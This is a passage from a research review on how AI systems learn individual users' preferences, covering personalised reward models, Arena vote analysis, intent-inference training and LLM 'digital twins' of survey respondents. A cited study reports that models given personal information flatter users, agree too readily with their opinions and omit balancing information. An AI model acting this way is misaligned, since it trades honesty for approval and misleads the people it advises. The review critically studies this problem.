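| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the ideal assistant's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Ideal assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most models without extra training learned little after the first round, even though the choices contained enough information for the ideal assistant to keep improving. After one choice, the ideal assistant was right as often as the best of these models was after five. Training models on the ideal assistant's guesses worked better than training them on the correct answers, probably because the guesses show what to recommend while the traveller's preferences are still uncertain. This training also improved performance at recommending hotels and shopping for real products online.

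*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined what this training had changed inside Gemma. The version that had learned from the ideal assistant agreed with its recommendations 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version that had learned from correct answers. When the first version disagreed, it tended to favour the ideal assistant's second choice over its last. In the network's middle layers, the researchers could also read estimates of the traveller's weights, in effect a user vector that the model had learned to build from the conversation. Changing these estimates changed the recommendations to some extent, so the model was at least partly using them.

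These experiments show that a model can learn how much a traveller cares about price. That is enough for recommending flights, but the weights leave out the traveller's reason for caring. The travellers normally chose exactly as their weights implied, but Tsvilodub and colleagues also ran tests in which some choices were random. One random choice made no clear difference to how often the trained models agreed with the ideal assistant, but three made them agree less often. Because these errors were random, the tests don't show whether a model could recognise a consistent error, such as always underestimating how tiring a stopover will be.

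Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, gave newer models a harder problem. A simulated customer divides a budget between two assets, only one of which will pay out, with equal chances for each. The customer's choices depend on risk aversion and on disappointment aversion, which is extra sensitivity to the worse outcome. A number β sets how much weight each outcome gets:

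weight on the better outcome = 1 / (2 + β)

The worse outcome gets the remaining weight. If β is 0, each outcome gets half. If β is 0.9, the better outcome gets 34% and the worse one 66%. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude received up to 125 of a customer's past choices, but not the formula. They then recommended how to divide the budget at 25 new sets of prices.

For a fairly typical customer, with β at 0.1, GPT-5's recommendations were less than 5% away from the best ones after five choices, and no better after 125. GPT-5 generally learned risk aversion better than disappointment aversion, and for this customer it behaved as if β were 0. That mistake is small, since it gives the better outcome 50% of the weight instead of 48%. GPT-5 made larger mistakes with customers who disliked disappointment but had little risk aversion. Even after 125 choices, it often advised them to split their holdings about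 equally when an unequal split was better at the given prices.

Claude learned both characteristics for most types of customer, while Gemini improved mainly with customers who strongly disliked disappointment. Three standard statistical methods improved for almost every type, so the choices contained the information that GPT-5 missed. However, Kim and colleagues judge learning largely by how much the errors shrink between 5 and 125 choices, which can underrate a model that was already accurate after five.

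GPT-5 made its most revealing errors when it had seen only one choice. For some customers, it then recommended putting nearly the whole budget into the more expensive asset at a wide range of prices. This is bad advice for anyone who prefers more money to less, because both assets were equally likely to pay. Kim and colleagues think GPT-5 was imitating the pattern in the one choice it had seen. The customer had probably bought mostly one asset because it was cheap, and GPT-5 kept recommending it after it became expensive. As in the Deep Value Benchmark, two explanations fitted the choice. The customer could have been favouring the cheaper asset or that particular asset, but here the first explanation was much more sensible because nobody has a reason to care which asset is called A.

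## Preference data on how much a model of the individual improves responses

A language model that reads someone's past choices in its prompt can misinterpret them, as GPT-5 did when it copied the pattern in a customer's only purchase. Developers can instead train a reward model on many people's comparisons and have it score answers differently for each person. Recent studies have estimated how much this improves the answers people get. Most measure which answer someone prefers, so they also indicate how well a system can do without knowing anyone's motives.

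### A separate score for each person

An ordinary reward model assigns a single score, r(x, y), to answer y for request x, regardless of who is asking. Suppose Ruth and her colleague both ask an assistant how interval training works. Ruth prefers a two-sentence answer and her colleague prefers a page, and each chooses their preferred length 95% of the time. If they supply equal numbers of comparisons, each answer wins half of them. The Bradley–Terry model then fits best when both answers have the same score, so it predicts each person's choices no better than chance.

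If three people in four are like the colleague, the long answer wins about 73% of comparisons and scores about 1 point higher. An assistant that maximises the score will give everyone the long answer, including people like Ruth.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, address this by adding a user vector z to the score, which becomes r(x, y, z). The short answer can then score 3 points higher than the long one with Ruth's vector and 3 points lower with her colleague's. The formula correctly gives each of them a 95% chance of choosing the answer they prefer, and the average training penalty falls from 0.69 to 0.20.

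Two neural networks learn this together. The first takes a few of a person's comparisons and estimates a range of likely values for z. The second uses a value from that range to score answers. The developer only needs to know which comparisons came from the same person. A wide range means the estimate for that person is uncertain, so the system can choose its next question to learn as much as possible about them. On two language tasks, Poddar and colleagues report improving on existing methods by 10 to 25%.

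Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use a simpler form, a weighted sum of base scores that all users share:

r_u(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the base scores, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights for user u. If φ₁ rewards brevity and φ₂ rewards detail, the short answer might have base scores of (3, 0) and the long one (0, 3). Ruth's weights of (1, 0) give the short answer 3 and the long one 0, and her colleague's weights of (0, 1) reverse those scores. This is the same arithmetic used to score the gyms, except that the system also has to learn the base scores, which come without labels. For each new user, it needs only a few weights, which it can estimate from a small number of comparisons.

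Weights of (0.5, 0.5) give both answers a score of 1.5. These weights fit both someone who doesn't care about length and someone who wants short answers on the bus and long ones at her desk.

### How user vectors fail

Poddar and colleagues noticed that the scores learned for one user can be far larger than those for another, because comparisons show only differences between scores. This makes it hard to train one assistant on all users' scores, so they kept the scores within fixed bounds.

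More seriously, the vector can end up containing no information. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested Poddar and colleagues' method on simulated users of four types, who favoured helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or obedience to instructions. The method predicted 57.0% of their choices, while a model that scored answers the same way for everyone predicted 57.1%. The second network could predict choices fairly well from the text of the answers alone, and had learned not to use the vector.

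Their remedy uses an imaginary opposite of each user, who makes the reverse choice every time. If the vector describes a user's tastes, reversing all her choices should roughly reverse the sign of every number in it. Training the first network to follow this rule raised accuracy to 61.6%. The vectors also formed a separate cluster for each type of user, so they can distinguish people with different values, at least when each person pursues only one value, but they don't show which cluster is the honest one.

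Scarce data also cause failures. Participants in PRISM, a widely used preference dataset, averaged only 5.7 conversations each. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) object that earlier weighted-sum methods estimate each user's weights in isolation and then treat the estimate as certain. Their method uses patterns common to many users to help fill in missing information about a new user. It also represents each user as a range of plausible positions instead of a single point, and gives uncertain scores less influence in training. They report better predictions than earlier methods on three datasets.

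Much of the evidence for such methods comes from simulated people. In Kim and Kim's study, GPT-4's ratings determined the users' choices. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), the language model GPT-6 Luna simulates the students whose tastes the system learns and supplies their judgements. These tests show that a method can recover a built-in taste, but not how much real people's tastes differ or how much people would gain if a system learned their tastes.

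### How much knowing the user is worth

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimate this from votes on Arena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two anonymous models, and then pick one, declare a tie or reject both. They fitted a model of voters' choices to 115,396 English-language comparisons from 2024 and 2025 and tested it on another 12,921.

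In their model, the value of an answer depends on its style, the model that wrote it and its accuracy. Style covers thirteen features, such as length, tables, emoji and links. A language model graded each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. Errors reduce an answer's value by

a × L(s)

where s is the accuracy grade, L(s) is the average user's loss compared with a perfect answer, and a is how much this particular user cares. The average of a is 1. A grade of 7 costs the average user 0.29 points, so by the usual formula a perfect answer beats an otherwise identical 7 about 57% of the time. A 7 beats a 3 about 73% of the time.

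Accuracy had the largest effect on choices, but users also differed widely in their tastes. The average user slightly prefers an answer with a table, but 42% of users would rather not have one, and 46% dislike emoji. Only 9% prefer shorter answers, so the disagreement between Ruth and her colleague is less typical than the frequency of such examples in the literature suggests.

Fradkin and colleagues then simulated 1,000 users with tastes drawn from these estimates. They collected ten models' answers to 4,916 requests and compared ways of choosing which answer to show each user. The baseline always showed the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten for the average user. The table gives the predicted share of cases in which a user would prefer the alternative method's answer to the baseline's, so 50% means no improvement.

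| What the system does | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| Picks the best of ten answers for the average user | 54% |
| Assigns each user one model to suit her tastes | 55% |
| Picks the best of ten answers for this user | 65% |
| The same, with tastes learned from 40 comparisons | 60% |
| Picks a model before seeing any answers, using the request and 40 past choices | 54% |
| Tells Gemini 2.5 Pro the user's tastes (100 requests) | 68% |
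| Picks among answers from six models, with and without such instructions (100 requests) | 77% |

Knowing only the request gives 54%, knowing only the user gives 55%, and knowing both gives 65%. When both are known, the user's tastes account for 69% of the total gain, measured in points of value. Forty comparisons close 58% of the gap between 54% and 65%, and ten close 29%.

Part of the 65% comes from having ten finished answers to choose from. When the system picked among ten answers from Gemini alone, it still achieved about two thirds of the gain. When it had to choose a model before any had answered, it reached only 56%, even with perfect knowledge of the user's tastes. Answers from the same model vary so much that it is hard to predict which model will do best on a given request.

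Telling one model what the user likes takes fewer resources. The researchers turned each simulated user's strongest tastes into at most four plain instructions, such as to be concise or use tables. The intended user then preferred Gemini's answers to ordinary ones 68% of the time, but those answers were no better than ordinary ones for the average user. This suggests the instructions adapted the answers to individuals instead of improving them for everyone.

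The system can work without information about why users have these tastes. One user may like links because she checks sources, and another because links make an answer look well researched. An instruction to include links suits both. But Fradkin and colleagues point out that their model assigns value to a link whether or not it works. A broken link would be useless to the first user, while the second might never notice. Links account for 42% of the gain from telling Gemini the user's tastes, and if they were worth nothing, the win rate would fall from 68% to 61%.

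All of these win rates are estimates from the choice model; no real users voted on the selected answers. The analysis also treats every vote as if it came from a different person, so the tastes it estimates aren't those of identifiable people. It infers how much tastes vary from the overall pattern of votes. That pattern can't show whether two people disagree about tables in answers or one person likes them on some days and not on others. The simulations assume that tastes last. If many don't, a record of someone's choices will help less in selecting answers than the results table implies.

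The models are also out of date, though Fradkin and colleagues consider their method more important than the exact figures. People disagree enough about style that the best answer on average is the wrong one for many of them, and this result seems the most likely to last.

### Raw histories and explicit criteria

Fradkin and colleagues gave Gemini a list of each user's true tastes, but real systems often have only a history of what the user has asked before. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tested whether reward models can use such a history to judge what a person wants from an answer.

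The test uses 2,830 questions from an existing dataset about art, lifestyle and society. Each comes with the user's earlier questions and a list of things she wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and another that deliberately avoided it. Human annotators rated both answers highly for accuracy, but for covering what the user wanted, they gave the first about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. A reward model passes if it gives the answer that followed the list a higher score.

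Without any information about the user, the best model was right 72 to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. This is well above the 50% expected from guessing because personal criteria overlap with ordinary good advice. For example, someone with a problem at work may want to hear about talking to her supervisor, which most people would consider sensible anyway. When Gemini 3 Flash had the criteria themselves, it was right 98 to 99% of the time, which isn't surprising because the same model had written the answers to fit or avoid those criteria.

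Adding ten of the user's past questions lowered the accuracy of standard reward models, which had not been trained on such material. Ma and colleagues therefore trained a separate model to write likely criteria for the current question based on this history. With these inferred criteria, reward models recovered the lost accuracy and often did better than they had without the history.

The effect of raw profiles was less clear for reward models trained to personalise. With a larger language model as the base, adding a profile helped in 12 of 15 comparisons. With a smaller one, it helped in only 5 of 15, and the smaller models were often more accurate to begin with. So a profile isn't harmful in itself, but a system has to learn how to use it. *APeB* (2026) likewise found, in tests of AI agents, that a model trained to use people's histories improved substantially when it had them, while general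 language models benefited much less.

This fits with Fradkin and colleagues' good results from plain instructions. A statement such as "prefers tables" applies directly to the next answer. A list of old questions about hiking and divorce doesn't, and the system has to work out what, if anything, it implies about a new question. (Written profiles in recommender systems raise similar problems.)

A user's history can also improve an answer without revealing anything about the user, because an old question and its answer may be a good example for the model to imitate. *Less Is Personal* (2026) describes how to test for this by replacing one of the user's records with a comparable record from somebody else and seeing whether the answer gets worse. If it doesn't, the record's benefit wasn't specific to that user. Comparing answers only with and without a profile doesn't show whether the benefit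 is specific to the user.

A reward model's high score on *Personalized RewardBench* doesn't guarantee good answers either. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to train an assistant and to pick the best of 16 answers. The least accurate model produced the second-best results in both uses. The benchmark still predicted the results better than two earlier benchmarks did, but the evidence is weak because it covers only six models.

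### Training a model to guess the reason

Some researchers want a model to work out the motive behind a question before it answers. Amirizaniani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering*, give the example of two people who ask whether to change jobs. One wants help comparing options, and the other wants to understand why she is unhappy. A list of pros and cons would suit the first much better. (The paper calls these reasons intents, but they are closer to motives than to commitments in Bratman's sense.)

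Their model reads a question, usually with the person's own account of her situation. It then reasons about the question, lists the likely intents, reasons again and writes an answer. During training it produces five attempts at each question and learns to favour those with higher rewards:

reward = λ₁ × (criteria covered) − λ₂ × (penalty for a generic answer) − λ₃ × (excess length of the intent list)

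The λs set the importance of each part. A second language model rates how well the answer covers the user's criteria. The generic-answer penalty applies if the answer resembles, or scores lower than, one written without a list of intents. Across six language models, training improved scores by about 7.5% on average over the strongest alternative.

No part of the reward depends on whether the listed intents are true. Amirizaniani and colleagues present this as an advantage because nobody has to label intents. But a model that wrongly infers that someone is burnt out can still receive the full reward if its answer covers the right points. Nobody checked the listed intents with the person who asked the question.

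The researchers offer indirect evidence that the lists are right. When they replaced a model's list with a random one, or removed it, scores fell sharply. For one model, the average reward on questions about art dropped from 0.41 to 0.20 with intents from another question in the same category, and to 0.07 with no list. But the same language model had scored 0.29 without this training or any personalisation. If the two sets of scores are comparable, the trained model had become so dependent on its list that it did badly without one. The fall therefore shows that the list affects the answer, but not that it describes the person accurately.

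An inferred reason can therefore help a system produce an answer even if it describes the person's motives poorly. This is acceptable if the system discards the reason afterwards. The mistake could matter much more if the system stores "burnt out" in a user's profile and uses it to interpret their next request.

### Real conversations and human judges

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) examines what happens when real people replace simulated users and model judges. It divides personalisation into three steps and has human annotators check each one. The dataset contains 550 conversations from 50 real users, and the studies used five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

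The first step was to extract lasting facts about users from their conversations. Three annotators judged 1,983 extracted statements about 77 users, 47 real and 30 simulated. The share they rejected or doubted was 22 percentage points higher for the real users. More than half of the doubtful statements generalised too far, such as a claim that someone was learning French, based on a single translation request. Others presented the content of a task as a fact about the user. For example, one person who asked for a fictional cover letter was recorded as having five years of marketing experience.

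These are errors rather than simplifications, and checking can remove many of them. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on the annotators' judgements to flag unsupported statements, then sent the flagged statements back for revision. In a test on 250 statements, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

The next step was to decide which facts should affect a particular answer. Each annotator considered about 20% of them relevant, while the models selected 40 to 60%. One small model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question, but no longer did so after training on human judgements. The models agreed with one another more than the annotators did, so agreement between several models is weak evidence that their selections are correct.

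Finally, the models wrote answers using only the facts that most annotators considered relevant. The same three annotators compared each answer with a generic one and rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better. On average, they rated personalised answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly better than the generic ones, and those from two of the open models worse.

That result counts against the assumption that more relevant information leads to a better answer. It is weaker evidence about what the users would have liked, because the annotators judging the answers were strangers. Ruth might welcome an answer that took account of her budget even if a stranger found it presumptuous. Zhang and colleagues agree that, ideally, users would judge the answers themselves. The study also identified real users by internet address, so one user's data may come from several people.

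The models gave higher ratings than the human annotators did. Some of the open models rated responses higher for including phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning", even though mentioning a fact about the user made almost no difference to the annotators' ratings. The best model judges' ratings correlated with the annotators' at about 0.37, while the annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only about 0.33 on average. The inflated scores are therefore a better reason to distrust the model judges than their low correlation with the annotators' ratings, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a sign of unreliability.

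Other studies differ on how reliable model judges are. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a model judge matched the majority of human annotators in 90% of cases, but the annotators were picking the answer that was "more personalized and useful", which may reward visible personalisation. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested a harder judgement, whether an answer makes appropriate use of what the system knows about someone. Across 403 scenarios, five model judges were unreliable and people did much better. The models often noticed that something was wrong, but when an answer had used too little of the user's history, they judged that it had used too much. Amirizaniani and colleagues relied entirely on a model judge to measure their 7.5% gain, although that judge had the easier task of checking an answer against a list.

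### Liking an answer and being helped by it

Even a perfect record of votes would show only which answers people liked. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of users give accuracy no weight, assuming that nobody prefers less accurate answers. Without that assumption, a model in which 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers fits the data equally well. Hardly anyone who asks a factual question wants a wrong answer. Some voters probably couldn't tell which answer was wrong, and the model that graded accuracy may have made mistakes. But a system that followed these users' apparent preferences would not favour an answer for being correct.

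The same problem arises when people like being agreed with. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with personal information about a user tend to give answers that satisfy her rather than balanced ones. They mention personal facts unnecessarily, offer a narrower range of information and agree too readily with her opinions. Someone deciding whether to leave her job might well vote for the answer that took her side when she needed to hear the other side.

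Longer studies can detect effects that a vote misses. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days. Some used an ordinary model, while others used one that remembered their conversations or had their survey answers. People with the personalised models came to differ from the others in how they sought advice and shared information. A system that learns from someone's choices may therefore also change what she asks for and tells it next.

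A person's vote is about the best evidence available for choosing between two ways of presenting the same facts, because her preference is most of what matters. The vote is much less informative when she wants the answer to help her achieve something. If Ruth prefers a short exercise plan with a table, her vote shows that she would rather read that one. To find out whether it got her exercising, someone would have to know that this was her aim and ask her again in six months.

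## Comparisons of people with AI simulations of them

Asking Ruth the same question again in six months is slow, and several companies now sell a quicker substitute. They give a language model a person's past answers and have it respond to new questions as that person would, creating what researchers call a digital twin. One of them, Simile, raised $100 million in February 2026. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) write in *Synthetic Personalities* that "every digital twin is by design a lossy representation", because no set of answers captures a whole person. Researchers can measure some of the loss by asking the person and the twin the same new question and comparing their answers.

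### Building and scoring a twin

Most twins involve no extra training. The builder puts the person's answers into the model's prompt, adds a new question and instructs the model to reply as that person. On a yes-or-no question, the twin scores 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. On a numerical scale, it gets partial credit for a near miss:

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

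If Ruth answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her AI twin answers 6, they differ by 1 out of a possible 6, so the twin's accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. People don't always give the same answer twice, so researchers often repeat the questions two weeks later and divide the twin's accuracy by the person's accuracy in reproducing their own answers. This ratio is called relative accuracy.

Two early studies reported encouraging results. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. In the study's original version, twins built from the transcripts reached a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. In *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues,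 2025), 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and other topics. Their twins were tested on 88 withheld answers, mostly from classic experiments on biased judgement. The twins' accuracy was 72% and the participants' own was 82%, which gives a relative accuracy of 88%.

A method that uses no information about individuals can also score well on these measures. In the November 2026 revision of their study, Park and colleagues report that predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone would have matched 59.3% of responses to the General Social Survey. Participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so this method has a relative accuracy of 75%. Researchers have to compare a twin with a model that has less information about the person to find out what the twin has learned about her.

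### Nineteen new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a team led from Columbia University, made this comparison on a large scale in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part in at least one. The topics included politics, privacy, hiring by algorithm, luxury goods and creativity. The researchers registered their plans and 164 outcomes in advance, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article. Many of the questions were new, so the language model couldn't have read about their results during training.

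Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with its person's answers to over 500 earlier questions, about 128,000 characters of text. Peng and colleagues compared these twins with the same model given only 14 demographic facts (such as age, income, education and political party), with the model given no personal information, and with random answers.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
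|---|---|---|
| Over 500 past answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no language model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

All the accuracy figures look high because it is hard to be very wrong on a bounded scale. If people's answers were spread evenly along a sliding scale, always guessing the middle would score 0.75. Simulations given the 500 answers were only 0.014 more accurate than those given no personal information, a difference of less than a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 7. Their improvement over simulations given demographics was too small to distinguish from chance.

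The last column measures whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers. Here the past answers did help, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variance between people. (The model with no personal information scored above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, and it responded to those differences.)

Twins did no better at estimating the group's average answer. The twins' average was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human average, which Peng and colleagues equate to the error of a survey of about ten people. A company that wanted only its customers' average opinion could estimate it more accurately by asking a few dozen of them.

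### Two kinds of correlation

Park and colleagues' original study reported a much higher correlation than the mega-study did. Peng and colleagues point out that much of the apparent conflict comes from calculating correlation in two different ways. Suppose Ruth, her colleague and her son rate their agreement with three statements from 1 to 7, and each person's AI twin gives the group's average.

| | "Exercise is good for you" | "I enjoy exercise" | "I exercise before breakfast" |
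|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Her colleague | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Her son | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Every twin | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The correlation between a person's three answers and their twin's is 0.94 for Ruth, 0.94 for her colleague and 1 for her son. The twins' answers reflect that people agree more with the first statement than with the last. Their accuracy is also high, at 0.89. But for any single statement, the correlation across the three people is undefined, because all three twins give the same answer. Researchers conventionally record this as a correlation of 0. The twins' answers therefore don't show that Ruth enjoys exercise less than her colleague does.

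Park and colleagues originally calculated the correlation across questions, and Peng and colleagues calculated it across people. Both are valid: correlation across questions is relevant to guessing which of several statements Ruth would agree with most, and correlation across people is relevant to guessing which of several people would most like a gym membership. Only the second kind of guess requires the twin to contain something particular to Ruth.

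*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found the same pattern in real data. Twins built from Twin-2K-500 with six other language models had accuracies of 68 to 72%. Correlations across a person's answers were medium to large, but those across people were mostly below 0.30 and no better than chance on about half the tasks.

Twins can also rank people better without becoming more accurate. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics answer 3 for both, so each is wrong by one point. Twins built from full profiles might answer 3 and 5. Each is still wrong by one point, but together they correctly show which person feels less in control. In the actual study, full profiles raised the correlation for this outcome from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy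 rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

### Whether the record or the model is at fault

A twin might predict poorly because the 500 answers lack the necessary information, or because the language model uses them poorly. Peng and colleagues investigated this with XGBoost, a standard statistical method that learns from examples. Unlike the twins, XGBoost could learn from other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. Even with 650 such answers and everyone's full profile, its correlation across people stayed below 0.29. The twins did as well as XGBoost with about 180 such answers.

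So the language model was using a fair share of the available information, and much of the loss came from the researchers' choice of questions. Five hundred answers about personality, reasoning and finances evidently leave out much of what decides whether someone will share an article or apply for a job. Some of what is missing may be chance, since people's answers shift from day to day. Changing the model didn't help much. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others, and their best correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off.

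Shortening the record often lowers accuracy only a little further. In the mega-study, a summary a tenth as long as the full profile worked about equally well. When Park and colleagues converted their interviews into bullet points, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. It fell by about two when they instead deleted a random 80% of each interview. Kinzinger and Hartmann, however, found that the original questions and answers worked better than a written summary for all three of their models. The difference was only 0.3 points with one model and nearly 10 with another, so the loss depends on the model.

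The kind of information may matter more than the amount. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) sorted the answers of 100 Twin-2K-500 participants into three profiles, covering their background, how they approach decisions, and their preferences and priorities. This improved predictions, and most of the gain came from the third profile.

### How twins distort people

Peng and colleagues identified five ways in which twins differ systematically from people. The most widespread was that the twins' answers varied less than the participants' did, which happened on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' answers were also closer to what the model would have said without any personal information (an average difference of 0.175, as a share of the scale) than to the answers of the people they simulated (0.252).

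Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, attribute much of this sameness to the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. A raw model learns to continue text by all kinds of writers, and this training teaches it to speak in one consistent voice. The researchers compared models before and after the training on five collections of conversations, and the raw models' imitations of human speakers were more varied and closer to the originals. Raw models sometimes wandered off topic, so the researchers also had a raw model write several candidate replies and an assistant choose one, which worked best overall. Their tests measured how realistic a reply was, not whether it matched a particular person's opinions, so it is uncertain how much the method would improve twins. In the mega-study, a model trained specifically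 on people's choices in psychology experiments did worse than GPT-4.1.

The second distortion is stereotyping, in which a twin relies on a person's demographics and neglects the rest of her record. The best evidence for it is that adding hundreds of a person's answers to 14 demographic facts barely improved accuracy. Full-profile twins also differed from demographic ones by only 0.132, about half as much as they differed from people, but this is weaker evidence. Both kinds of twin are the same model with the same 14 facts, so they should resemble each other. People's own answers in Twin-2K-500 shifted by about 0.18 over two weeks, so even an excellent twin would differ noticeably from its person.

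When a person's motives are unusual for her group, a stereotyped twin is most likely to be wrong where she differs from the group. Suppose most women of Ruth's age and income in some city choose a gym by price. A stereotyped twin would recommend the $30 gym, and Ruth's stated preference for training with a friend would hardly affect the recommendation.

Twins were also more rational than the people they simulated. On questions with a correct answer, such as those about fees and surcharges, they tended to answer correctly when those people didn't. They didn't show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior version of an option makes people more likely to choose the original, or the compromise effect, in which people favour whichever option is in the middle. Giving a model someone's poor scores on reasoning tests apparently isn't enough to make it reason as badly as that person.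 These results fit Liu and colleagues' finding that models predict people will choose more rationally than they do.

When people are asked to guess how many countries there are in Africa, they are swayed by whatever number the question mentions first. Zhang and Ma report that twins built with the model Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, more than 99.9% of the time. In another question, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine that carries a smaller risk than the disease it prevents, apparently because harm from acting feels worse than harm from doing nothing. Across the five models for which Zhang and Ma report a figure, between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins refused. A person who refuses has a motive that her twin lacks, even though its profile may describe her in great detail.

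Well-known experiments can hide this problem. Twins in the mega-study showed a strong tendency to stick with a default option in a famous version of the experiment, but not in a new version, probably because the model's training data described the famous one. Depending on the model, Zhang and Ma's twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of 16 effects that the human participants in Twin-2K-500 had shown.

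The remaining two distortions are uneven accuracy across groups and a bias towards certain opinions. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views. They were also more trusting of other people than their human counterparts were, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and more comfortable with hiring by algorithm. A company that tested a hiring algorithm on twins could therefore underestimate how much applicants would mind it.

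Zhang and Ma also tested whether a personality score means the same thing for a twin as for a person. In people, agreeing with a statement like "I worry a lot" is a moderately good sign of a generally anxious temperament. For the scores to be comparable, it would have to be an equally good sign in twins. No model met this standard in their main personality study. More than half the statements differed significantly between people and twins in how closely they tracked the trait, and the link was often stronger in twins. A real person can worry constantly about her health and hardly at all about money. If her twin shows the same level of worry about both, it loses a difference that would help to explain her choices.

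### Later twins

Some twins from 2026 do considerably better than the mega-study's. Kinzinger and Hartmann built theirs from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey not designed for this purpose. They used up to 766 answers from each of 500 people to predict 183 other answers. Their best accuracy was 0.788, and their best correlation across people was 0.590, three times the mega-study's correlation. For one model, they directly measured the benefit of personal information, which raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 in the mega-study.

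The questions partly explain the difference. Kinzinger and Hartmann split a single survey at random, so the twins often had answers on closely related subjects. About two thirds of the questions to be predicted concerned migration, housing, work or income, and only about seven of the 183 concerned attitudes, values or personality. What someone has said about her house is a better guide to whether she has a garden than to why she wants one. The study is good evidence that a model can fill gaps in a person's record, but weaker evidence that it can predict her response to something new.

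The revised version of Park and colleagues' study is closer to a test of attitudes. It uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than the one used in the mega-study, and compares several kinds of information about the same people.

| Method | Accuracy on the General Social Survey |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Twin from demographics | 60.4% |
| Twin from survey answers | 69.3% |
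| Twin from interview | 69.4% |
| Twin from both | 72.8% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers, with both | 75.2% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographics were hardly better than guessing the most common answer, while using a person's own account of herself made a large difference. The richer twins also reversed two of the mega-study's results. They agreed with the person they simulated 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time, whereas demographic twins were closer to the generic simulation than to the person. They also agreed more often with the person than with a prediction from her demographics. Their answers varied more too, with a spread that was 87% of the human spread, compared with 70% for the demographic twins.

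Part of the improvement came from answers that were already in the interviews. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that duplicated interview questions, but they estimate that the transcripts still contain the answer to about one survey item in ten and give grounds for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For instance, someone who says she is a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. This is a legitimate way to predict an answer, and a good reason to let people talk freely, since they bring up things nobody thought to ask about.

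The extra information did not make the twins better at predicting choices that involved real money. Participants played five economic games, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for twins built from demographics and 0.29 for twins built from both interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Richer information reduced seven of the eight measured distortions, but not the twins' excessive rationality.

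Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may record people's expressed values without showing how those values affect their behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. Ruth might sincerely describe herself as generous but be generous mainly when somebody is watching. An AI simulation based on that description would predict her answers to questions about generosity better than it would predict what she does with $20.

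Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used Dutch people's survey answers from before 2023 to predict later ones in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* Their simulations came closer to the overall distribution of answers, especially on stable attributes and values, but were still limited at predicting individuals. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a system that learns explicit rules for when a fact about someone should change a prediction, and in which direction. These rules worked for new people and new products in a pricing task, but the evidence doesn't cover other kinds of question.

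### Matching an intention without its reasons

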